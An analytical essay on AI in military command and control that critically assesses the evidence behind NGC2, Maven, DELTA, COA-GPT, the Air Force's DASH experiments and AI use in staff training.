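Matei and Reed argue for deliberate information asymmetry, in which far more data flows up the chain of command than comes back down. Most writing on military networks instead assumes that everyone should see as much as possible. Matei and Reed start from the finding that too much information makes decisions worse. Units in the field produce most of the data but have the least time to read it, and their radio links may be weak. Mission command, they add, already works this way, because detailed reports go up and a short statement of intent comes down. They see the military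 decision-making process (MDMP) as another example, since the staff study a great deal and send out only essential tasks. AI would let an army manage this asymmetry deliberately and with some precision, rather than by habit.

A platoon leader under fire does not want the corps's logistics tables. The difficulty is who decides what is relevant. Matei and Reed open with a fictional Ukrainian captain, a brigade intelligence officer, whose screen shows a *suspected* armoured column, with intermittent heat signatures and a pattern that *may* indicate an artillery staging point. The captain requests a strike without needing the full feeds, and it lands moments later. They present the scene as a success, but every clue in it is uncertain. The captain sees only what the filter let through, and can ask for missing information only if something on the screen suggests that it exists.

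The scheme also would not prevent micromanagement. Matei and Reed acknowledge that a clear view of the battlefield can tempt senior commanders to closely supervise every tactical decision. But their proposal narrows only the tactical team's view and leaves higher headquarters with access to everything, so the software would not restrain a general who wants to direct a platoon.

Matei and Reed propose checking whether the flow of information works with four measures, one for each stage of the OODA loop. Data density is the number of signals that arrive each minute. Fusion latency is the time it takes to turn them into something usable. Decision-cycle compression is how much faster information moves from detection to an order and then to action. User trust is the commander's confidence in the output, which software could estimate from how often the commander adopts its recommendations.

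A trial by systems-engineering students at West Point is cited as evidence that AI shortens the decision cycle. AI decision aids cut the time from sensing a target to shooting at it by 30%, from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. The trial was an academic simulation, so it provides little evidence of how the aids would work for a tired staff with a failing network.

None of the four measures tests whether the picture was right. A system would score well on all of them if it quickly delivered a false report and the commander believed it. The trust measure is the riskiest, because it gives the highest score to a commander who accepts every recommendation, including the bad ones. A useful fifth measure would sample the reports the filter held back and count how many the commander should have seen.

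### Foundational, contextual and situational data

Matei and Reed sort data by who should receive it, while Pfaff sorts it into three layers by how it supports a judgement. The layers come from an unpublished 2024 monograph by Joseph O'Callaghan and correspond roughly to the strategic, operational and tactical levels of war.

Foundational data changes slowly and serves as a common reference. It includes maps, strategic intelligence, supply networks, contracts and policy documents. Contextual data combines intelligence, operations, supply and public information to help a commander understand a campaign. Situational data comes from sensors, weapons and soldiers, and changes by the minute. The drone image of eight vehicles is situational, the fuel shortage in the enemy brigade in that area is contextual, and the load limit of the only bridge out of the valley is foundational. Together they might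 suggest that the vehicles have stopped because they cannot leave, which the image alone would not show.

Analysts combine the layers through what intelligence officers call object-based production. They create one digital object for each person, place or thing, and every new report about it goes into the same "bucket". The system also needs an ontology, an agreed list of categories and relationships, so that "vehicle" means the same thing in the supply and intelligence databases. Pfaff favours linking records closely enough that new information in one place updates the others. This keeps the picture current, but it also spreads errors. If the foundational record gives the wrong load limit for the bridge, every assessment that depends on that limit will be wrong, even if the drone's images are good.

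Pfaff also borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as what type of vehicle appears in an image, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may remain uncertain however much data arrives. Machines have improved most at puzzles. Pfaff thinks they can also help with mysteries by suggesting explanations for the staff to test, but holds that commanders remain responsible for the judgement.

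Pfaff illustrates what AI changes by comparing it with an older headquarters in which separate sections collect and match everything by hand, but acknowledges that this headquarters is a straw man. Real headquarters already use a good deal of software, so AI probably improves on current practice less than the comparison suggests.

### The architecture of NGC2

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's attempt to build such a system for its whole field force. It is meant to replace separate programs for artillery, supply, airspace and other functions with shared data that many applications can use. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, describes four layers:

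- **Transport** moves information between users by radio, satellite and other links.
- **Infrastructure** provides the computers and storage, some in the cloud and some that can work without it.
- **Data** gives all applications a common source, and includes AI and analytic services.
- **Application** contains the tools that soldiers use, among them the common operational picture.

Most of the fusion, storage and ranking described above belongs in the data layer, but that layer would get only a small share of the money. Of the $3.3 billion that GAO found in the fiscal 2026 budget request, about $2.95 billion (89%) was for transport and infrastructure, $215 million for applications and $140 million for the data layer. These proportions fit the Army's earlier experience, in which many clever command-post tools failed because connections were unreliable.

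The Army could use a shared data layer to give everyone the same picture, or to give each level the narrow view that Matei and Reed want. How much each person sees depends on the access rules and filters built on top of the layer.

### Trials in two divisions

The Army paid two companies to build competing prototypes. The weapons and software maker Anduril worked with the 4th Infantry Division, which tried all four layers. Lockheed Martin's version went to the 25th Infantry Division, which ran it on hardware from an interim programme called C2 Fix. The 4th Infantry Division held a series of exercises called Ivy Sting from August 2025. According to Pfaff, the network grew over the series from one firing system and one command node to three firing systems and six nodes.

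According to GAO, evaluators from the Army Test and Evaluation Command saw progress in the AI applications and in sharing data with allies during an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026. They judged the communications links resilient, though the exercise had not fully stressed them. They left testing of the data layer on a poor or jammed network for later. This gap matters because a shared picture is hardest to maintain when units cannot reach each other.

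The largest test was Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert in July 2026. It lasted ten days and involved about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). The 4th Infantry Division fought a dedicated opposing force. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, afterwards called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army leaders*). The Army declared NGC2 ready for wider use and credited it with letting soldiers deal with more targets in less time. Its announcement included no times, error rates or comparison with a division using the old systems.

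*Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes problems that reporters saw. Computers performed so badly in the heat that soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and a new set of drones had no connection to NGC2 at the time. A drone outside the network can still help the soldier flying it, but its images reach the shared picture only if somebody passes them on by hand.

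### Where fielding stands in late 2026

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to lead the common data layer, which is built around Anduril's Lattice software. DefenseScoop (2026) linked the choice to a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion the Army had awarded the company in March. Since then the Army has begun to equip units beyond the two trial divisions.

| Formation | What it is getting | Stage |
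|---|---|---|
| 4th Infantry Division | All four layers | Division-level test finished in July 2026; a year of refinement follows |
| 25th Infantry Division | A second software prototype on C2 Fix hardware | Trials throughout 2026; more equipment planned for fiscal 2027 |
| III Armored Corps | Transport and infrastructure only | Deliveries under way in September 2026 |
| I Corps | All four layers | Software deliveries planned from October 2026 |

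III Armored Corps is the first formation to replace its old network, which the Army began fielding in 2004, with the new NGC2 baseline. An Army official confirmed that the corps was not receiving the whole system (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). It now has better radios, satellite terminals and servers, and will get NGC2's data and application layers later.

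The Army signed two sets of contracts in October. Anduril's is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, but the base period covers only $162.8 million and focuses on extending the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific, where its units may be thousands of miles apart. Nine other companies will share $93.6 million over one year to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The applications will run on a data baseline that Anduril built with Palantir, Raft, Striveworks and the Army.

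How fast the Army fields the system depends on money. I Corps wants it across the formation by the end of September 2027, when the fiscal year ends. Its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, told reporters in October that the pace was "based on resources available" and outside his control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a schedule naming which units it would equip each year after 2027 nor a cost estimate for the whole effort, and the Defense Department accepted its recommendations to produce both. Officials say the 4th Infantry Division's full set costs more than $1 billion. At that rate, 11 divisions would cost over $11 billion, excluding corps headquarters and upkeep, though officials expect an airborne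 division to cost less than an armoured one.

### The security memo of September 2025

A shared data layer also concentrates risk, and the first prototype had serious gaps. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official in the Army chief information officer's office, wrote that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting undetected access. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

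Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Without a log, investigators would struggle to establish who had changed or deleted a record, so an enemy who got in might corrupt the commander's picture as well as read it.

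Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and a Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. According to Collins (2025), the Army had resolved the risks by early October. By August 2026 officials were describing a stricter routine. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use, and that teams keep scanning it afterwards.

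Flaws are normal in a prototype, and the Army appears to have acted quickly on these. But after the fixes of autumn 2025, the evaluators of the early 2026 exercise still listed a review of vulnerabilities among their future work.

### Maven and its efficiency figures

The Maven Smart System has been in use longer than NGC2, and most of the numbers in this debate come from it. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon approved in April 2017 to analyse drone video. According to Lawfare, an early demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps and a group of technology companies developed the present system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. By May 2025 the system had 20,000 active users, according to the director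 of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025).

Matei and Reed say Maven cut the time needed to process satellite imagery to recommend strikes from 12 hours to under a minute. They cite the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a campaign group, but on its page the figure is for passing targeting data. The figure appears to come from Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, in the Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The article probably dates from the summer of 2024, since Tyagi (2024) covered the same experiments that August.

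Cogbill was talking about the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020. Soldiers used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open, then sent its data to a Marine missile unit. This "digital target pass" between two services' systems took 743 minutes, and Cogbill said that it later took less than one. The 743 minutes came from the first attempt at a new method, which is usually slow, and not from soldiers' earlier practice. Cogbill's account does not cover how long people took to study the image, how often the algorithm was right or how many trials produced the later figure. The gain is real and useful, because transferring data by hand wastes a lot of time, but it does not show that AI analyses an image 700 times faster.

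The second claim is that 20 people in the corps's fire-support cell, which plans artillery and other strikes, could do work that took far more people in the Iraq War. Pfaff takes it from CSET's 2024 report. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* puts the older number at roughly 2,000 and describes the two cells as comparably efficient. That would make each person a hundred times as productive. But the cells worked about two decades apart, with different sensors, weapons and enemies, so software explains only an unknown part of the difference. The headcount also leaves out work that moved elsewhere, such as to the engineers who maintain the system. Pfaff, who observed the corps's experiments over four years, attributes the reduction more to a new division of work between people and machines than to speed. Whatever the exact ratio, a smaller cell also helps because large headquarters are easier for an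 enemy to find and hit.

Other figures are lower. A senior targeting officer cited in the same Wikipedia article estimated deciding on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which is about 2.7 times as many, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and calls this ten times what was possible before. Lacey's total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's pace. Maven was presumably in use throughout, so other factors must account for much of the first day's total, such as target lists drawn up before the war and the aircraft and missiles available.

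These gains range from less than threefold to more than 700-fold because they measure different things. A single data transfer can become hundreds of times faster while an officer's decisions speed up much less, as Amdahl's law would predict. All the figures measure speed or quantity, not how many targets were correctly identified. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

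### DELTA in Ukraine

Ukraine's DELTA has been tested in a way no exercise can match, because an army has used it across a long front against an enemy trying to defeat it. It began as a digital map and grew into a cloud-based system for the whole Ukrainian military. Its Avengers application detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once. Another application, Vezha, processes drone footage so that analysts can identify objects. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA exchanged data with 15 command systems from ten countries.

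DELTA shows that detection, fusion and a shared map can work at scale during a war, and that allied systems can connect to them. Matei and Reed regard it as compelling evidence for AI-enabled command, but they give no figures for how often Avengers mistakes a decoy or a civilian vehicle for a target, or for how Ukrainian units fared with and without the software. Ukraine's experience is therefore better evidence that such a system can survive in combat than of how much it improves a commander's decisions.

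## How AI drafts courses of action and orders

Language models can draft courses of action (COAs) for a commander, or the order for a chosen COA, within minutes. Checking whether the plan would work is much harder, because a bad plan can be as well written as a good one.

### COA-GPT, the starting point in 2024

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an Army Research Laboratory experiment that illustrates the basic method. The researchers built a planning assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, and tested it on TigerClaw, the river-crossing attack scenario that the laboratory had already used for its game-playing programs.

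The user types the mission, which in the test was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The user then adds a short description of the terrain, with the coordinates of four bridges, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its type and exact position. One version of the program also received a satellite image with the units drawn on it.

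Doctrine goes into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. COA-GPT's prompt had only a few sentences of doctrine, which named the forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks. It also included an instruction to explain why each COA passed four standard Army tests. A COA should be feasible (the force has the time, space and resources), acceptable (the advantage justifies the risk), suitable (it accomplishes the mission) and distinguishable from the other COAs.

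Each plan has a name, a summary and one command for each of the 16 friendly units. A unit can be given only two commands: move to a point and fight anything it meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Software draws the plan on a map, the commander comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the plan. Once the commander approves it, a simulator plays it out. The first plans take seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes.

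Neither command includes a time, so a plan could not have the tanks wait until the mortar had fired. The plans also could not include much of what a staff works out in a wargame, such as who moves first and who needs which road.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version and ran each plan ten times in StarCraft II, scoring the runs with much the same points system as in the laboratory's earlier test. They compared the scores with those of earlier reinforcement-learning programs and of one human expert, who played 15 games.

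Without any feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the earlier programs, including one trained in 112,000 simulated battles. The version that also received the picture only matched them until a human corrected its plans. The best version's mean score was 3.4% below the human's.

COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than any of its rivals, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the human and the other programs could give new orders throughout the battle.

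The effect of feedback is harder to interpret, because the researchers used the same two scripted comments each time. In the first, they said both aviation units should attack the enemy's aviation. In the second, they said the scout should hold one bridge alone, and the ground units should split into two groups and advance on the enemy's two artillery units. These comments contain most of a plan, so the better scores show that the model followed good instructions but are weak evidence of its own tactical skill. The sample was also small. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs of each version in effect tested five plans.

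COA-GPT's clearest advantage was flexibility, because a language model needs only a new description when the map or the forces change, while a program trained by reinforcement learning may need retraining. But Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT on only one scenario and left other terrain to future work.

### Automating the steps around the plan

COA-GPT covered one part of planning and took the enemy's positions as given, though planners in a real headquarters have to estimate them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes software for the whole planning phase. Park, Shim and Kim work for South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state defence research agency. They argue that armies with fewer soldiers and longer-range weapons must plan for larger areas than staffs can manage by hand.

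Park and colleagues' design starts with intelligence preparation of the battlefield, the study of terrain and enemy capabilities to forecast the enemy's likely courses of action (COAs). A language model interprets the plan from higher headquarters alongside maps, images and other data. The system then develops friendly COAs and tests them with wargaming models suited to the size of the unit. Park and colleagues want to combine written rules, which people can inspect, with machine-learning models, which adapt better but are harder to explain.

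They warn that a poor forecast of the enemy's courses of action will lead to a poor plan. Automation could make such mistakes harder to catch, because a wrong forecast might pass through every step and end up in a well-formatted order before anyone has examined the forecast. Their paper presents a design but no test results, and they note that secrecy keeps public evaluations of complete systems scarce.

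### Turning a spoken plan into an order

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave AI the more limited job of writing up a plan its officers had already made. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie describe the method in an essay for the Modern War Institute. They served on the brigade's staff during an exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

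Twelve hours into planning, the lead planner put on a headset, stood at a map and talked through a complex defence for 20 minutes, covering terrain, routes, positions and contingencies. The intelligence and fire-support officers added details. One program transcribed the discussion, and an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders arranged the transcript in the standard format. The staff had a first draft of the brigade's order 30 minutes later.

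The captains see this as the most important use of AI in the exercise. Officers usually work out tactics by talking, and somebody then has to take notes, interpret them and rewrite them as doctrine requires. Details of the commander's intent can get lost in the process. The method may also ease McDowell and colleagues' concern that automation removes the discussions through which staff officers come to understand a plan, because the tool needed the officers' discussion as input.

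The staff used AI for other paperwork too. One tool picked out tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. Another updated timelines and matrices whenever the plan changed. The brigade produced three full orders, each in about 23 hours. Under the one-third rule, that would suit operations starting about 69 hours after the division's order arrived. The captains say that most brigades are slower but give no times for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI.

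The planner, the commander and the operations officer developed the courses of action (COAs) by hand, without AI. The captains call this division of labour their most important finding, but it was a choice based on doctrine, not the result of a test. Nobody asked the software for a COA, so the exercise does not show whether its plans would have been worse.

The drafts were polished but contained serious mistakes. The captains report wrong unit names, phase lines (map lines that mark stages of an advance) in the wrong order, invented names for control measures, and travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. For a column moving at 20 kilometres an hour, that is an error of 10 to 20 kilometres. The section chiefs caught these errors because they checked everything. The captains do not say how many errors there were or how long the checking took. They recommend that units keep a single authoritative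 copy of each product and name a person to validate each type.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies work with battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The developers have about two weeks to build and test a tool for one part of the battle managers' job.

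The first sprint, in April 2025, concerned which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, from attacking a target to resupplying a unit. According to an official Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the crews worked through a scenario without AI, then similar ones with the new tools. The average decision took a seventh of the time with AI, and the software found three times as many valid solutions. But the crews always used AI second, so practice may account for part of the gain.

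In the second sprint, in July 2025, crews choosing weapons for targets received ranked lists of options, often with reasons. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone, with similar accuracy. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

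Officials gave very different figures for how much AI speeds up planning. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that machines produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in about 16 minutes. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that recommendations came 16 times faster. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without AI. A 16-fold gain would cut that to about 38 seconds, so Ohlund's figure may include the time a person takes to read the list and choose.

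Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No crew can read 300 options for each problem, so ranking the best ones first matters more than producing so many. Claude said that some machine plans would not have worked and that their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An officer who knows little about sensors would probably miss such an error.

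In the third sprint, in September 2025, people and software drafted courses of action (COAs). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the best-known figures. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their COAs were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's COAs met that standard.

| Sprint | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
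| DASH 1, April 2025 | Find possible actions | Decisions seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions; error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds; 16 or 400 times faster, depending on the measure | Error rates similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft COAs | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable and valid; people 48% |

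### What counted as a usable plan

The 97% figure depends on what "viable and tactically valid" meant. Henley's account does not say what the scoring rules were, how many COAs were scored or who scored them. Ohlund said the software considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. The assessors therefore probably asked whether a force could carry out the plan with what it had, much like the Army's test of feasibility. Henley does not say whether anyone played the plans out against an enemy who fought back, and a feasible plan could still fail that test.

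The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and Henley gives no average for all seven. The best of seven tools will usually look better than the average one, and the best human crew would probably have scored above 48%.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund described other advantages the software had over the crews. The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and often forgot or misremembered it. The software had the same pages, but the company behind the 97% tool had cleaned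 up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its program could use. A headquarters in combat would need someone to do that work each time the data changed.

The result is still meaningful under these conditions, because officers in a real war will also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that accurately retains 20 pages of weapons data would help them. The figures are good evidence that a well-prepared tool can apply a known set of constraints faster and more reliably than tired people outside their specialty. How the tool would compare with an experienced staff on a familiar problem is still unknown.

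The practical gain also depends on how many plans a staff makes. If each human COA has a 48% chance of being valid and the chances are independent, a staff that drafts three has an 86% chance of at least one valid plan (1 − 0.52³), but it still has to recognise which plans are valid. Software that reliably spotted invalid COAs could therefore help almost as much as software that wrote better ones. DARPA's *Improving battle planning through AI* describes an effort to build such a tool, which would use simulation models to judge COAs and would itself be tested for speed and accuracy.

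Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating COAs was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Nguyen's comment suggests the crews would have edited the plans, but the published percentages compare people with machines and do not measure how well the two performed together.

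### Arithmetic, maps and memory

The Army War College reported less encouraging results. Wilcox and Metcalf write that in experiments with staff officers from the Army's headquarters for North America, language models did not calculate reliably, did not reason properly about geography and lost track of information beyond their context window. The college was using Scale AI's Donovan system, which in a July 2025 game ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

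Calculation is the easiest weakness to fix. A language model on its own produces an answer token by token, so it may give a plausible travel time without working it out. An AI agent can instead send the journey to a route planner or the sum to a calculator, which will reliably find that a column covering 45 kilometres at 18 kilometres an hour needs two and a half hours. The agent can then put the result in the order. The result can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong, for instance if the agent uses the road speed for a column that has to cross a muddy field.

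Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, similarly found that an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo was good at summarising documents, but thought it would need connections to other tools to plan routes or manage supplies. When they repeated a conversation on another day, some of the answers changed for no apparent reason. This would be awkward for a staff that had to explain why its plan had changed from one day to the next.

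Geography is more difficult, because a map contains relationships that a list of coordinates leaves out. Two hills a kilometre apart may have a ravine between them that no truck can cross. The version of COA-GPT that received a satellite picture initially scored lower than the text-only version. Mapping software can calculate slopes, lines of sight and driving times from elevation data, and a language model can then use the results. In the third DASH sprint, tools planned routes and fuel in under a minute, which suggests that such combinations can work. Henley does not say how much of this work language models did and how much ordinary software did.

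Planning lasts for days, so a model may contradict an assumption from the first morning if it has fallen outside the context window by the second night. Larger windows help, and software can also keep decisions and assumptions in a separate record and supply them to the model with each prompt. That record must stay current, which is one reason the Fort Polk captains insisted on a single authoritative copy.

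Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, most obviously in mathematics, so the finding about calculation is the most likely to be out of date. A retest could give a current model the same planning problems with and without a calculator, mapping software and a stored record. This would show which weaknesses are in the model itself and which a staff can fix by adding tools.

### Can a model explain something new?

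Wilcox and Metcalf raise a deeper objection that such tools would not resolve. They argue that command requires abductive reasoning, or inferring the best explanation for something new, and that generative AI cannot do it. Pfaff takes nearly the opposite view. He calls AI-enabled systems "particularly valuable in supporting abductive reasoning" and thinks such reasoning matters more in combat than speed alone.

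Bayes' rule can rank the explanations an analyst has listed, but adding a new one to the list takes abduction. In Pfaff's example, armoured vehicles are too scattered for a defence and too irregular for an attack. An analyst who considers only those two explanations might give each a 50% chance and estimate that such a pattern would appear in 2% of attacks and 1% of defences. Bayes' rule then makes an attack 67% likely, although neither explanation fits well. If someone then suggests a feint, the analyst might give it an initial 10% chance, leaving 45% for each of the others, and estimate that 30% of feints would look like this. The feint then becomes the most likely explanation at 69%, and the attack falls to 21%.

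Wilcox and Metcalf base their claim that AI cannot do this on an exercise held on July 1, 2025. Army strategists on a basic course had to recommend American policy after a Chinese cyberattack, with help from Donovan. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which was not in the scenario but which the person running the exercise considered plainly relevant. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model had no way to identify its relevance.

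The exercise is poor evidence for so general a claim. The students also missed Taiwan, which does not show that people are incapable of abduction. The facilitator's simpler explanation was that Taiwan had dropped out of the news. Any large language model has processed a great deal of text about the link between China and Taiwan, so mentioning Taiwan would have required recalling a familiar connection at the right moment rather than reasoning without precedent. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal, and they do not report whether anyone asked Donovan what the proposal had overlooked.

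They also argue that a model will tend to hold back novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances because it is trained on existing text. Research mathematics had already given strong evidence against this before their article appeared, because systems using language models had found results they could not have reached by only repeating old patterns. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model wrote short programs and other software scored them, found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with no three in a straight line. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve, which works in a similar way, found how to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

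However, both programs worked on precisely defined questions, and other software could easily score every attempt and discard the failures. A commander usually cannot try out one plan after another, and may never learn whether an explanation of the enemy's behaviour was right. The difficulty in the Taiwan exercise was also noticing that the question had left something out, an ability that solving a well-posed problem does not test.

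Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the same word. Wilcox and Metcalf mean a decision made despite unknowns, which they expect one mind to make. Pfaff means a process in which people and machines gradually form and test explanations together. His example of armoured vehicles is hypothetical, but the staff at Fort Polk did something similar. Their executive officer had an AI tool generate awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and brought the questions to a staff meeting. A good question could reveal a gap in the plan, while the staff lost a few seconds on each irrelevant one.

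Language models can therefore help a staff think of explanations it has missed, especially when the explanations are easy to check. The order of work also matters because a machine's first suggestion can anchor everyone's thinking. A fair test would hide an important factor in a set of scenarios, have officers and a model list explanations separately, and count how often each found the factor.

### An enemy who reacts

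Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, objects in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that even a good explanation of the present may be a poor guide to what the enemy does next. The paper uses COA-GPT as a case study and bases this objection on three points from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. First, numbers do not measure courage, will or the commander's skill. Second, each side responds to the other, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. Third, information in war is often wrong.

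COA-GPT's test left out all three difficulties. It measured success only by points for crossings and losses. The enemy's ground units moved to fixed positions and waited, while its aviation flew a set patrol. The model also received the exact position of every enemy unit. A plan that scored well under those conditions might fail against an opponent who blew up a bridge or moved artillery overnight. Goecks and Waytowich recognise part of the problem and want future simulations to include enemy commanders with their own intentions.

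Gallitelli cites the Vietnam War as a warning. The Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress there by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of the enemy's determination. Planning software could repeat this mistake if it optimised whatever was easy to count. A program rewarded for destroyed vehicles would favour plans that destroyed vehicles, whether or not this helped achieve the commander's desired end state.

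Gallitelli still sees value in calculation. He cites a database of 752 battles that supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates, and notes that Clausewitz himself considered superior numbers the most common element in victory. Human staffs also learn from past wars and misjudge their enemies, so the objection applies to them too. It is strongest against plans that have never been tested against an active opponent, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

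An adaptive opponent in the simulator would address part of the objection, and the Air Force has begun work on one. According to G2Xchange, the tender for a DASH sprint in July 2026 called for software that could assess the enemy's counter-moves while deciding where to place forces and how to supply them. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that, according to Ohlund, the experiments were now using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Henley gives no figures for how well the software predicted the enemy's counter-moves.

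## AI planning and wargaming at the Command and General Staff College

Wargaming lets a staff test a plan against an enemy who reacts, but doing it by hand is slow and staffs often skip it. Instructors at the Command and General Staff College have used language models to try to make wargaming quick enough that staffs will do it.

The college has taught Army officers at Fort Leavenworth since 1881. Its commandant, Colonel Ethan Diven, describes its four schools in *Driving PME Modernization* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), an article on professional military education (PME). The Command and General Staff School teaches majors to plan for divisions and corps. The School of Advanced Military Studies (SAMS) trains a smaller, selected group of planners, and the other two schools prepare commanders and civilian managers. *About the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published by the CGSC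 Foundation, a charity that supports the college, puts the main school's enrolment at nearly 5,000 a year. Most of these students presumably learn at a distance, since *CAC Commander emphasizes influence of a field grade officer at CGSOC graduation* (Hauck, 2026) reports that the ten-month residential course had 951 graduates in May 2026, 120 of them from other countries. Many graduates later run a battalion's operations or its staff, so habits they pick up at the college spread through the Army.

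### The case for decision dominance

Edward Olson and John Yanikov, two instructors at the college, make the fullest argument for AI in *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). They use "decision dominance" to mean that a commander can assess the battlefield, decide and strike faster than the enemy. They want machines to take over repetitive staff work, such as sorting data and formatting products, while officers supply experience, creativity and ethics. The staff should then finish sooner and have more time to think. Lieutenant General Jim Isenhower, who commands Fort Leavenworth, likewise told the CGSC Foundation's *Foundation News* (2026) that "in the next fight, decision speed will be decisive."

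Olson and Yanikov say students must learn the planning process before they speed it up with AI, because an officer who does not know what a sound analysis contains will not notice what the software left out. They compare careless use of AI to an inexperienced planner whose mistakes get through because nobody follows the process. Their students first discuss what AI might do, then use it for single planning steps, and later build their own agents. One group built a tool that mapped what the enemy's main source of strength depended on, so planners could look for weak points.

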